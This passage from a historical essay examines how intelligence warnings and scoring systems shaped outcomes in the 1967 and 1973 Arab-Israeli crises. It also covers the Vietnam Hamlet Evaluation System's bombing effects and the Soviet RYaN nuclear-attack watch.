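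Nasser may therefore have had aims of his own. According to the American estimate of his motives, the Israeli threats and his prestige were probably not enough to explain everything he had done. He might have decided that his army, once properly deployed, could withstand an Israeli offensive, which would make the risk of war acceptable. If so, the warning gave him an opportunity to act as much as a reason. He rejected Amer's plan for an Egyptian first strike, which suggests that he wanted to gain from the crisis without starting a war.

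The Soviet motive is the most disputed part of the story. *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967* (Ginor, 2003) argues that the warning was deliberate disinformation, meant to make Egypt do something that would provoke an Israeli strike so that Soviet forces could then intervene against the "aggressor". The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* describes a later volume of archival research, which argues that Moscow did not intend to start a war.

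Elbahtimy also disagrees with Ginor, mainly because of what Soviet officials told an Egyptian delegation in Moscow from 25 to 28 May. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Egyptians that "what you achieved is enough". Semenov, who had passed on the warning two weeks earlier, pleaded with them not to start a war and said that the Soviet Union was no match for the United States. Some of this fits Ginor's theory too, because a plan to make Israel the aggressor would require Egypt not to fire first. But if Soviet leaders had expected to fight beside Egypt within days, they would probably have rushed arms to it, and they agreed only to speed up deliveries in July and August. The talks are good evidence that Moscow did not want a war in late May, but weaker evidence of what it knew on 13 May.

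The warning produced the war only if three things are true: Israel had no plan to invade Syria that summer, Nasser would have stayed out of Sinai if nobody had told him about the brigades, and Israel went to war because of what Egypt then did. The first is likely, although Israel might still have raided Syria, in which case the Soviet report exaggerated a real danger. The second is the most doubtful. When Amer ordered the army to move, a day after the warning, he gave the brigades as the main reason, but that may not have been the real one. The CIA's estimates from the time support the third well.

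Even then, the fit is imperfect, because Semenov predicted an attack on Syria by 21 May, and Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June and invaded Syria only on the 9th. Only a looser belief came true, that Israel was about to make war on its Arab neighbours. In a speech that the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* discusses, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, still maintained that the warning of Israel's aggressive intent had been valid. If he believed this, he had made the mistake that Merton described and taken the result of a false belief as proof of it, but if Ginor is right, he was covering up a lie. Overall, there is strong evidence that a false report started the crisis, and reasonable evidence that there would have been no war that June without it.

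### The alarm of spring 1973

Israel captured Sinai from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the 1967 war. By 1973 Sadat was president of Egypt and was threatening to fight if diplomacy did not return Sinai. Israeli military intelligence doubted that he would. It relied on what Israelis later called "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the October war, this was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

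An earlier alarm began in November 1972, when the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, received reports that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal "close to zero". The prime minister, Golda Meir, was less sure and told her ministers: "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." A few weeks later, news arrived that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment, as the Israel State Archives' *December 1972* recounts.

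On 24 April 1973, Zeira told the cabinet that "authorized sources" had warned of a joint Egyptian and Syrian air and ground attack in May. He thought Egypt was only trying to convince the world that it wanted a war, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. In minutes quoted by Shalom (2024) in *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War*, Zeira called the likelihood that Egypt would open fire in May "very small".

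American analysts saw much the same evidence. In an April memo, *Egyptian Military Intentions*, CIA director Schlesinger (1973) noted reports that Sadat was talking more often and more seriously of breaking the ceasefire. The National Security Council's *President's Wednesday Briefing* (1973) of 16 May reported that other Arab states had sent Egypt more than fifty aircraft, but called the evidence about Sadat's decision inconclusive. In *Middle East Military Situation* (Schlesinger, 1973), the CIA doubted that Sadat would try a major operation within six weeks.

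The CIA also worried that the threats could cause the war they were meant to make unnecessary. Its analysts recalled that in 1967 most Arab governments had been unable to resist "giving the situation a shove once it has started rolling". On 17 May, in the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), they wrote that Sadat might create such an atmosphere of crisis that doing nothing would seem more dangerous to his hold on power than attacking. They expected no substantial fighting in the next few weeks, but thought the danger would rise if the Soviet-American summit in late June brought Sadat nothing useful. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*, Roger Merrick, a fairly junior analyst in the State Department, went further and put the chance of war within six months at better than even unless the United States made a credible peace effort.

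Meanwhile, Israel updated its war plans down to division level, shared its analysis with Washington and called up some reserves. No attack came in May.

### Deterred, or never coming?

Most Israelis afterwards believed that Egypt and Syria had been about to attack and that the Israeli measures had deterred them. The historian Yoav Gelber disputes this in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013). He uses Egyptian memoirs about the war preparations to argue that no attack was due in May, and minutes of Israeli meetings to argue that neither the government nor the general staff thought war was imminent. Their measures were for the medium and long term. The reserves came for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. More than 400 tanks and heavy weapons took part in the parade on 7 May, according to All Israel News' *50 years later, looking back*.

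Gelber explains the alarm differently. Libyan Mirage jets and Iraqi Hunters arrived in Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for an Egyptian attack. Israeli intelligence could no longer use the conception to rule out war, and the government told the army to prepare for one at the end of the summer.

The quiet May is compatible with several quite different accounts of what Egypt intended.

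| What Egypt intended | If Israel had taken no measures | What the May warning was |
|---|---|---|
| To attack in May, until the Israeli measures deterred it | Attack in May | A self-defeating prediction |
| To attack in May, until it chose to wait for diplomacy | No attack in May | Right about the plan, wrong about the outcome |
| To attack later in the year | No attack in May | Right about the war, wrong about the date |
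| To threaten without attacking | No attack in May | A false alarm that Egypt encouraged |

How much anyone should learn from the lack of an attack depends on how well they think the measures worked. Suppose an analyst thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that Egypt would attack in May unless Israel deterred it, and that an alert would stop 80% of such attacks. After a quiet May, the chance that Egypt would have attacked without the alert is still 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. If an alert would stop only 10% of attacks, that chance falls to 9%. The outcome doesn't show which of these assumptions is right.

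Settling the dispute requires evidence about Egyptian decisions, such as a dated attack order and the reason for withdrawing it. The American documents tend to support Gelber. In a White House memo of 15 May, *WSAG Meeting on Mid East Tensions*, Saunders (1973) reported no military signs of practical preparations, and two days later the CIA estimated that any sizable attack would need more preparation. However, American analysts were just as doubtful in the first days of October, when the preparations were real. The Egyptian memoirs Gelber uses were also written by people who knew how events had turned out.

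Egyptian statements about being deterred would not settle the question either. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, an opinion piece, cites an Israeli army inquiry which found that Egypt and Syria had deliberately fed Israel false reports of how much they feared it. They knew how heavily Israeli assessments depended on deterrence. A self-defeating prediction in May 1973 therefore remains possible, but the case for it is weak, and Gelber's account fits the known documents better.

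### The effect on October

In either case, American and Israeli analysts had now seen another warning pass without a war. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a CIA history, says that Sadat had "cried wolf" many times in two years, and that negotiations had "seemingly averted" an Egyptian attack in May. As a result, the United States expected him to back down again. Penney thinks it was reasonable to read the manoeuvres near the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights as exercises like those Egypt and Syria had held in earlier years. On 29 September the CIA circulated a detailed report of a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions, but on 4 October American intelligence still called major hostilities unlikely.

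Israeli intelligence made the same mistake. The Agranat Commission found that Israeli intelligence had received numerous warnings and explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise like earlier ones. Its estimate of war remained "low probability", and even "lower than low". Zeira had said much the same in April and appeared to have been right, which probably made it harder to argue with him in October. But if Israeli measures did deter an attack in May, his forecast that spring came true partly because others had prepared for the war he thought unlikely.

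The false alarm was probably only part of the cause. The commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: loyalty to the conception, Zeira's unfounded promise that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves, and the misreading of the reports that came in before the war. It did not include the spring alert. Israeli confidence also had sources unrelated to that alert. In a speech on 17 July, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, pointed to the thaw between the superpowers and the weakness of the Arab states, and Shalom concludes that the belief that war was unlikely rested on far more than the military balance.

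Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, argues that Israeli leaders erred less by misreading Arab intentions than by continuing to underestimate how well the Arab armies could fight. From 24 September Dayan worried about a Syrian attack on the Golan Heights, after the general in charge there reported an unprecedented build-up. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes how the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert on 5 October although Zeira considered war extremely unlikely. Elazar did not call up the reserves. Gelber points out that the government had ordered the army in the spring to be ready by the end of the summer, which was the right timing, but that the army ignored the order when the time came.

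The warning that finally persuaded Zeira came from Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who was informing for the Mossad. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan told the Mossad's chief, Zvi Zamir, that there was a 99% chance Egypt and Syria would attack on 6 October and a 1% chance Sadat would change his mind. Zamir's message reached Meir before dawn that day. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that it included a suggestion that Israel might prevent the war by making the plan public. If Israel had done so and Sadat had called off the attack, Marwan's warning would have looked like one more false alarm. Instead, the attack began at about two in the afternoon, four hours earlier than Israeli intelligence expected.

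## Computer-scored hamlets and air strikes in Vietnam

Historians can only argue about what Egypt would have done in 1967 or 1973 if other governments had acted differently, but the Vietnam War offers better evidence. From 1970 the American military used a computer program to grade the security of thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets, and planners considered the grades when choosing where to bomb. Because the program rounded its scores, some hamlets got worse grades than others that were almost identical, and planners bombed the hamlets with worse grades more. Comparing the two groups can show the effects of the bombing.

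The United States was trying to keep South Vietnam from falling to the Viet Cong, an insurgent movement backed by communist North Vietnam. The war in the countryside had no front lines, so American officials measured progress by how secure each hamlet was, a hamlet being one of several clusters of houses that made up a village. In 1967 they set up the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American advisers graded hamlets from A to E on their own judgement. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match actual conditions. A consulting firm then designed a revised system, which ran from July 1969 to 1973 and replaced the adviser's overall impression with a calculation.

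### From 169 questions to one grade

The revised system asked 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and others quarterly. American district advisers and their staffs answered them together with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. The typical district had 36 hamlets. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) compares an adviser's job to that of a sheriff in a small American county who must identify the dangerous towns.

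The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups called submodels. For each submodel, it started with a flat prior, treating the hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then used Bayes's rule to revise these probabilities after each answer. It multiplied the probability of each class by the chance that a hamlet in that class would produce that answer, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

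Suppose a submodel has only two questions. The adviser reports that no armed insurgents entered the hamlet last month and that the hamlet chief sleeps at home. The chances in this table are invented.

| Class | Points | Chance of no incursion | Chance that the chief sleeps at home | Product | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90% | 90% | 0.810 | 58.9% |
| B | 4 | 70% | 60% | 0.420 | 30.5% |
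| C | 3 | 40% | 30% | 0.120 | 8.7% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.020 | 1.5% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 5% | 0.005 | 0.4% |

The flat prior doesn't affect the final probabilities because it multiplies every class by the same 20%. The program then averaged the points, weighted by the final probabilities, which gives 4.46 in this example. It rounded this to 4, so the hamlet got a B on that submodel. A score of 4.4999 became a B, while 4.5001 became an A.

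The dividing lines were partly arbitrary. For one submodel, the designers got the probabilities by sending officers a survey that began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, and according to an earlier version of the study, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016), their probabilities often did not add up to one. The designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. In the example above, suppose the officers had put the chance that the chief of a C hamlet sleeps at home at 20% instead of 30%. With no change in the hamlet itself, its score would have been 4.51 and its grade an A.

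Finally, the program combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until it had a single grade. It combined two scores by averaging them and rounding down. For example, scores of 4.7 and 4.49 became 5 and 4, which average 4.5, so the result was 4, or a B. Scores of 4.7 and 4.5 both became 5, so the result was an A. A difference of 0.01 on one submodel could therefore change a hamlet's overall grade.

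### From the grade to the air strike

Military planners received the overall grade for each hamlet, which also circulated widely among American and South Vietnamese military and civilian leaders. Nobody saw the unrounded scores, because the computer never printed or saved them. An early draft of the study, *Bombing the Way to State-Building?* (Dell and Querubin, 2016), attributes this to the computer's limits. Decades later, Dell and Querubin recalculated the scores from the answers on surviving computer tapes and from probability tables they found in an uncatalogued collection at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington.

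The grade did not select targets automatically. Air force histories list hamlet security as one of several considerations, along with the goals in the region, the safety of friendly forces, the location of ground battalions and the movements of the enemy. Corps commanders planned most strikes in advance, within a fixed quota, and more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to assign an aircraft to a mission, but the military shortened this procedure as the number of missions grew. A planner with a quota to fill and little fresh intelligence may well have relied on a letter grade.

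### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

The Americans bombed where the Viet Cong were already strong, so comparing all the bombed hamlets with all the others would reveal little about the effect of bombing. Kocher and colleagues found that in late 1969 the Americans bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as those under full government control. Low grades, bombs and guerrillas were all found in the same places, so it was impossible to separate cause from effect using the records alone.

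Dell and Querubin avoided this problem with a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances assign a treatment almost at random. They calculated how far each hamlet's scores were from the nearest cutoff between two overall grades, then compared hamlets just below a cutoff with hamlets just above it. Their sample includes about 12,000 hamlets, each counted once, when it first came close to a cutoff.

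Dell and Querubin first checked whether the grade affected the bombing. In the quarter after a rating, air or artillery strikes hit near inhabited areas in 28% of months on average. Scoring just below a cutoff between grades raised that share by 5.4 percentage points. The difference averaged 4.4 points from then until the American withdrawal in January 1973. They attribute it mainly to aircraft, since ground troops do not seem to have used the grade.

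Hamlets just above and just below a line were very similar before the rating. Strikes in the previous quarter differed by only 0.1 points, and the Viet Cong had attacked both groups about equally often since 1964. Of more than forty characteristics compared in the quarter before the rating, only two differed by more than the usual margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. Hamlets just below a line had slightly worse supplies of manufactured goods and of food other than rice. Advisers could hardly have pushed a favoured hamlet over a line, because they knew neither its unrounded score nor the program's probabilities.

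The most convincing check comes from the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated grades but officials did not circulate them. If planners had some other reason to bomb the hamlets just below a line, those hamlets should have been bombed more during the pilot too. But the share of months with strikes in the following quarter was 1.6 percentage points lower for them than for hamlets just above the line, a difference well within the margin of error. So the extra bombing from 1970 on happened because people saw the worse grade.

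Dell and Querubin also checked whether the grade affected anything besides bombing. In the quarter after a rating, it made no measurable difference to American ground operations, naval attacks, South Vietnamese forces or the government's development teams. Bombing is therefore the most likely cause of what happened next in the hamlets with the worse grade.

### What the bombing did

The bombing made the Viet Cong stronger. This table gives the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average, which was strikes in 26% of months. The ranges in the last column are based on the study's standard errors.

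| Outcome | Average | Estimated change, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 | 4 to 26 |
| Active guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | 5 to 49 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 | 6 to 45 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to 18 |
| Viet Cong extortion of residents | 27% | +23 | 2 to 44 |

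The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size, and the result for attacks could be due to chance. The number of guerrilla squads is the most informative outcome because their members were local part-time fighters, so more squads meant that more villagers had joined, not just that the Viet Cong had moved units in. Dell and Querubin also found little effect on neighbouring areas, and any effect there tended to go in the same direction.

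The table scales up a much smaller difference. Being just below a line raised the share of months with strikes by 4.4 percentage points, and the step from no strikes to the average is about six times as large. The gap in guerrilla squads between hamlets on the two sides of a line was only about 4 or 5 points. Scaling this up assumes that each extra month with strikes does the same amount of harm. Subtracting 27 from 38 does not show that only 11% of villages would have had a guerrilla squad without the bombing.

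The bombing also weakened the government's hold on the countryside. Compared with no strikes, the average level of bombing lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 percentage points and lowered access to primary school by 16 points.

People joined the side that was drawing the bombs partly because the bombs were inaccurate. Only half of those dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed within 447 feet of the target, so they could easily kill farmers instead of guerrillas. One American leaflet showed a flattened village and warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this." But unarmed villagers had no way to make armed insurgents leave. Kocher and colleagues point out that when violence falls equally on people who help the insurgents and people who do not, staying out of the insurgency no longer keeps anyone safe. Dell and Querubin think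 grievances mattered more than lost income because the economic damage was smaller and came later, although their economic data are poor.

The worse conditions were then recorded in the next quarter's questionnaire. The hamlet's score fell, and planners became more likely to bomb it again. Dell and Querubin use this feedback to explain why a rounding accident in one quarter still affected the bombing until the end of the American war. In an early draft, they called this a potential "vicious cycle" in which bombing killed some insurgents and led even more people to join them.

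### Could the records have created the result?

Most of these outcomes come from the same questionnaire as the grades, so biased reporting could explain them. An adviser who knew that aircraft had bombed a hamlet might have reported more Viet Cong there to justify the strikes, or fewer to show that bombing worked. Dell and Querubin checked the results against other sources. In opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a line reported more Viet Cong terrorism and thought less of the police. South Vietnamese officials also kept filling in the questionnaire for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect of the earlier bombing was about the same. American counts of enemy dead are less useful because they mixed civilians with insurgents.

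Recorded security may also have worsened because troops searching near bombed hamlets found more guerrillas. Over the rest of the war, friendly troops were 17 percentage points more likely to operate near a hamlet with average bombing than near one with none, and they may have noticed guerrillas whom nobody would otherwise have reported. But this cannot explain the whole effect, because recorded security had already worsened in the first quarter after the rating, when there was no measurable increase in troops. The troops may also have caused some of the later harm, since they brought their own firepower.

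Critics have attacked the Hamlet Evaluation System since the war itself, mainly for making the American effort look more successful than it was. David Donovan, who saw the data collection while serving in Vietnam, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers rushed the job, left it to subordinates and inflated their answers over time. These flaws would be a serious problem for estimating how much of the country the government controlled, but they matter much less for comparing similar hamlets, unless advisers inflated the answers more on one side of a scoring cutoff than on the other. Dell and Querubin add that scores tended to get worse during the years they studied, which is not what steady inflation would produce.

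### Was the first grade wrong?

There is good evidence that acting on a low grade made hamlets more hostile. But a self-fulfilling prediction error also requires a prediction that would otherwise have been false, and this case fits that requirement less well. The grade rated a hamlet's security in the quarter that had just ended, so it was not a forecast, and it could have been accurate. In a simplified version with a single score, a hamlet at 3.49 gets a C and one at 3.51 gets a B, and both grades are correct to the nearest whole number.

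But the planners used the grades to decide where to bomb over the following months, which only made sense if they expected the grades to stay roughly right. They treated the C hamlet as more dangerous than the B hamlet, although the two were practically the same. The extra bombing then made the C hamlet more dangerous. The planners' belief that it was more dangerous was therefore a self-fulfilling prediction error, even if each grade was accurate when the computer printed it. Anyone who checked the grades against the next quarter's events would have found more guerrillas in the C hamlets, and might have concluded that the program was good at telling hamlets apart.

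This argument applies only to hamlets with scores near a cutoff between grades. Dell and Querubin report that large changes in the score accompanied real changes in security, so the program measured security with some accuracy. Most D and E hamlets were probably dangerous before their grades led to any bombing. Nobody knows how much of the gap between the best and worst hamlets came from the bombing.

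Most of the evidence comes from fairly safe places. About 35% of the sample was near the line between A and B, and another 46% was near the line between B and C. The chance of a strike in a given month was about 5% for hamlets that barely got an A and 10% for those that barely missed it. It rose from about 25% to 30% across the line between B and C. It was about 50% on both sides of the line between C and D, so the natural experiment provides no evidence there. The largest jump, from about 55% to nearly 75%, was between D and E, but only 3% of the sample was near that line.

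The study's results also don't cover hamlets that planners would have bombed whatever the grade because they had detailed intelligence on an important target. The effect there could have been different. The study also can't provide the full no-action rate, because the Americans bombed the hamlets just above a line too, only less often. It still comes closer to that rate than an army's files normally allow, and nobody had to run an experiment. The same comparison could test any current system that turns a continuous score into a flag at a fixed cut-off, if someone keeps the scores.

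### Does force usually make more enemies?

Kocher and colleagues used a different method to examine how American bombing earlier in the war, in September 1969, affected control of more than 10,000 hamlets by December. They counted a hamlet as bombed if an attack came within two kilometres of its centre. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control in July, about 50% of the unbombed ones had moved towards the government by December, compared with 39% of the bombed ones. Among those under full insurgent control in July, 51% of the unbombed ones were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 74% of the bombed ones.

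These figures could mean that the Americans bombed the places where they were losing. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, terrain, levels of development and insurgent control, and the bombed hamlets still tended to have more insurgent control afterwards. In another test, they used Viet Cong control in July and August to predict the bombing in September, and estimated the effect of that predicted bombing on control in December. Dell and Querubin doubt that this test works. It assumes that, once control in September is taken into account, control in the summer affected control in December only through the bombing, but strong insurgents may stay strong for many other reasons.

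The two studies agree that bombing helped the Viet Cong. But the main data in Kocher and colleagues' study all come from the 1969 pilot, before planners received the new grades, so the study is not evidence about whether the program caused the bombing.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the border between two military regions. The US Marines commanded the northern region and put more effort into development projects and small units that lived in the villages, while the US Army commanded the southern one and relied more on heavy firepower. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets on the Marines' side less often and were less likely to have armed men there, though their political organisation was about equally common on both sides. This is weaker evidence than the rounding comparison, because the two services may have differed in other ways and the sample is only about 300 hamlets.

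The best-known contrary evidence comes from Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatist and Islamist insurgents. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near populated places between 2000 and 2005. He paired each shelled village with a similar unshelled one and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Shelling therefore appears to have reduced attacks by about 24%.

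The comparison is valid only if the Russians fired more or less at random. Lyall gives two reasons to think they did. The base responsible for 71% of the strikes practised "harassment and interdiction", firing at irregular times without evidence of enemy movement. Lyall attributes the other base's shelling mostly to accidents and drunken soldiers. A 2009 Duck of Minerva blog post, *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency*, doubted that harassment fire is truly random. Lyall had partly guarded against this by matching villages on earlier insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps, but matching cannot account for information that only the Russian gunners had.

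Souleimanov and Siroky (2016), in *Random or Retributive?*, also object that fewer attacks in the shelled village over the next few weeks do not prove that shelling works, because insurgents may respond later or somewhere else. Lyall thinks the shifting of attacks elsewhere was a limited problem in Chechnya, where insurgents mostly organised by village and seldom raided together. The 90-day limit is harder to defend if grievances build up slowly.

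Both results could also be right. Lyall suggests that shelling can turn residents against insurgents who cannot protect them, and that insurgents who depend on local support may then hold back. Kocher and colleagues think this was more likely in Chechnya, where the insurgents were local and decentralised, than in Vietnam, where the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support. They also point out that attacks can fall because insurgents have taken full control of a place and no longer need to fight there. This may explain part of the difference between their findings and Lyall's. It is less helpful for explaining Dell and Querubin's results, which also include an estimated increase in attacks, though that estimate is not very reliable.

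If the Russian fire was as random as Lyall believes, it was not based on any assessment of the villages, so there was no prediction for the results to confirm. But if an army chose its targets with a scoring program and the population reacted as it apparently did in Chechnya, the program's correct warnings would be self-defeating. In Vietnam, the bombing instead made the grades look more accurate than they were.

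## The Soviet watch for a nuclear attack, 1981 to 1989

A warning system can mislead the people who run it even if it doesn't change what the enemy does. From 1981 to 1989 the Soviet Union ran Operation RYaN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", in which intelligence officers around the world searched for signs that the United States was about to launch a surprise nuclear strike. The United States was planning no such strike, but the officers kept reporting signs of one.

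Two feedback loops could have made the Soviet fear look justified. In the inner loop, headquarters in Moscow and its stations abroad alarmed each other. In the outer loop, Soviet alarm would lead to military measures, the United States would respond with its own, and Moscow would mistake these for the attack preparations it had predicted. Some accounts also claim that a computer model contributed to the fear.

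### Why Moscow feared a surprise attack

In May 1981, a few months after Ronald Reagan became president, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced a joint operation by the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, to watch for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States. They announced it at a closed conference of KGB officers. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), Andropov told the officers that the United States was preparing such an attack.

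The fear had some basis in the state of Soviet forces. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, found that Soviet nuclear forces had been highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. No bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, most missile submarines were in port, and probably no more than three political leaders could authorise a launch. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets believed that these could reach the Moscow area with about eight minutes of warning, although the missile's actual range was too short.

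Andropov seems to have understood that being vulnerable to an attack is different from being about to suffer one. In May 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German minister of state security, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. The conversation appears in East German files published with commentary in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer.

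### What the stations had to look for

KGB stations received their first instructions in November 1981. A telegram to the London station in February 1983 set out seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find possible shelters, check the stocks held by blood banks, watch the people who would make nuclear decisions, and keep track of the heads of churches and banks. Moscow estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

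By October 1983 a KGB research institute had filled seven binders with possible indicators, which are observable signs that analysts treat as evidence of preparations for an attack. These grew into a catalogue of 292, grouped as political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Some were sensible. Schaefer and colleagues note that the watchers had identified two aircraft from which the president would govern during a nuclear war. Others were more doubtful, such as activity in the White House car park and the treatment of the most important documents at the US National Archives. Some, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, were modelled on how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war.

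A list of 292 indicators produces alarms even in peacetime. If each has a 5% chance of turning up in an ordinary month for innocent reasons, about 15 will turn up every month. If Moscow demands more effort and the stations notice twice as many, the count rises to 29 because of the extra searching, although nothing has changed in Washington. A fixed threshold, or a comparison with earlier quiet months, might have helped analysts interpret the count. But the KGB and the East Germans do not appear to have ranked or weighted the indicators, and Schaefer and colleagues found nothing to show how many they would have treated as a sign of attack.

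In July 1984 the KGB set up a special division for RYaN within its foreign intelligence arm. The East German files mention 300 new posts and 50 officers. The KGB may have created 300 posts to transmit and evaluate RYaN reports, with the 50 officers coordinating the work. Or all 300 posts may have belonged to the new division, and the KGB, which had trouble finding qualified people, may have filled only 50 of them.

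East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, supplied much of the KGB's foreign intelligence but began systematic work on RYaN only in 1985. In 1986 its foreign branch reported that it covered 226 of the 292 indicators "to varying degree". The report does not make clear whether the branch had found anything alarming.

### How the reports fed the fear

The main witness to the feedback loop inside Soviet intelligence is Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He described "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more.

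The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives examples from March 1984. The head of the London station told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The information came from a British newspaper, but the station sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to a BBC report. Moscow had asked about blood drives, so the station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised this report as especially interesting.

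Nobody had to invent evidence, because Britain did have cruise missiles and people were giving blood. But the reports seldom gave a source or any context, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell whether information came from a newspaper or an agent. None of the London officers who worked mainly on RYaN believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected that the station's own alarmist reports were partly to blame. The people best placed to correct the error knew about it, but Moscow kept accumulating reports of apparent signs of war.

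Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who recalled that RYaN information also went into daily briefing books for the Politburo, the committee that governed the Soviet Union.

Still, most of the detailed evidence comes from one station and one defector. The East German files support Gordievsky's account of what Moscow asked for, but they contain less evidence of how the answers affected anyone in Moscow. The London station often failed to send its fortnightly report, and Moscow had to remind it. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, remembered RYaN as a series of regular reports that a given country was *not* about to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Reports like that would have calmed a reader, so the loop was probably weaker in some places or years than in London in early 1984.

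Some senior officers recognised the danger of fooling themselves. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Markus Wolf, his East German counterpart, that they needed more precise indicators and had to avoid being deceived. Wolf added that someone must constantly check whether developments "actually constitute a crisis or not".

### The computer model

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board used almost the same name, VRYAN, for a computer model. While the stations looked for signs that the United States was preparing an attack, the model estimated whether the Soviet Union had become so much weaker that the United States might be tempted to attack.

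According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

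| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model gave by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo every month. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that they gave particular weight to a number from a computer.

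The score may have been roughly right. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime aims. The weak point was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. They started from this assumption and could not have tested it with better figures on Soviet labour or currency. A stagnating Soviet economy would have lowered the score, and the analysts would have read the fall as a growing risk of war.

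It is also uncertain how well any of this worked. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) found that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983. That autumn Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the work was still with a research institute and that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Wolf wrote that, judging by past Soviet experience, computer plans were in danger of "not getting implemented". According to *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021), Warsaw Pact intelligence officials still thought in 1986 that the technology needed significant improvement before anyone could base a decision on it.

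These doubts do not quite refute the American account, because Kryuchkov and Wolf may have been discussing a planned system for processing the stations' indicators, while the KGB already had an older and simpler model of national power. But the sources disagree about where the model was. The board placed it in the KGB, while Gordievsky described a large model of this kind in the defence ministry.

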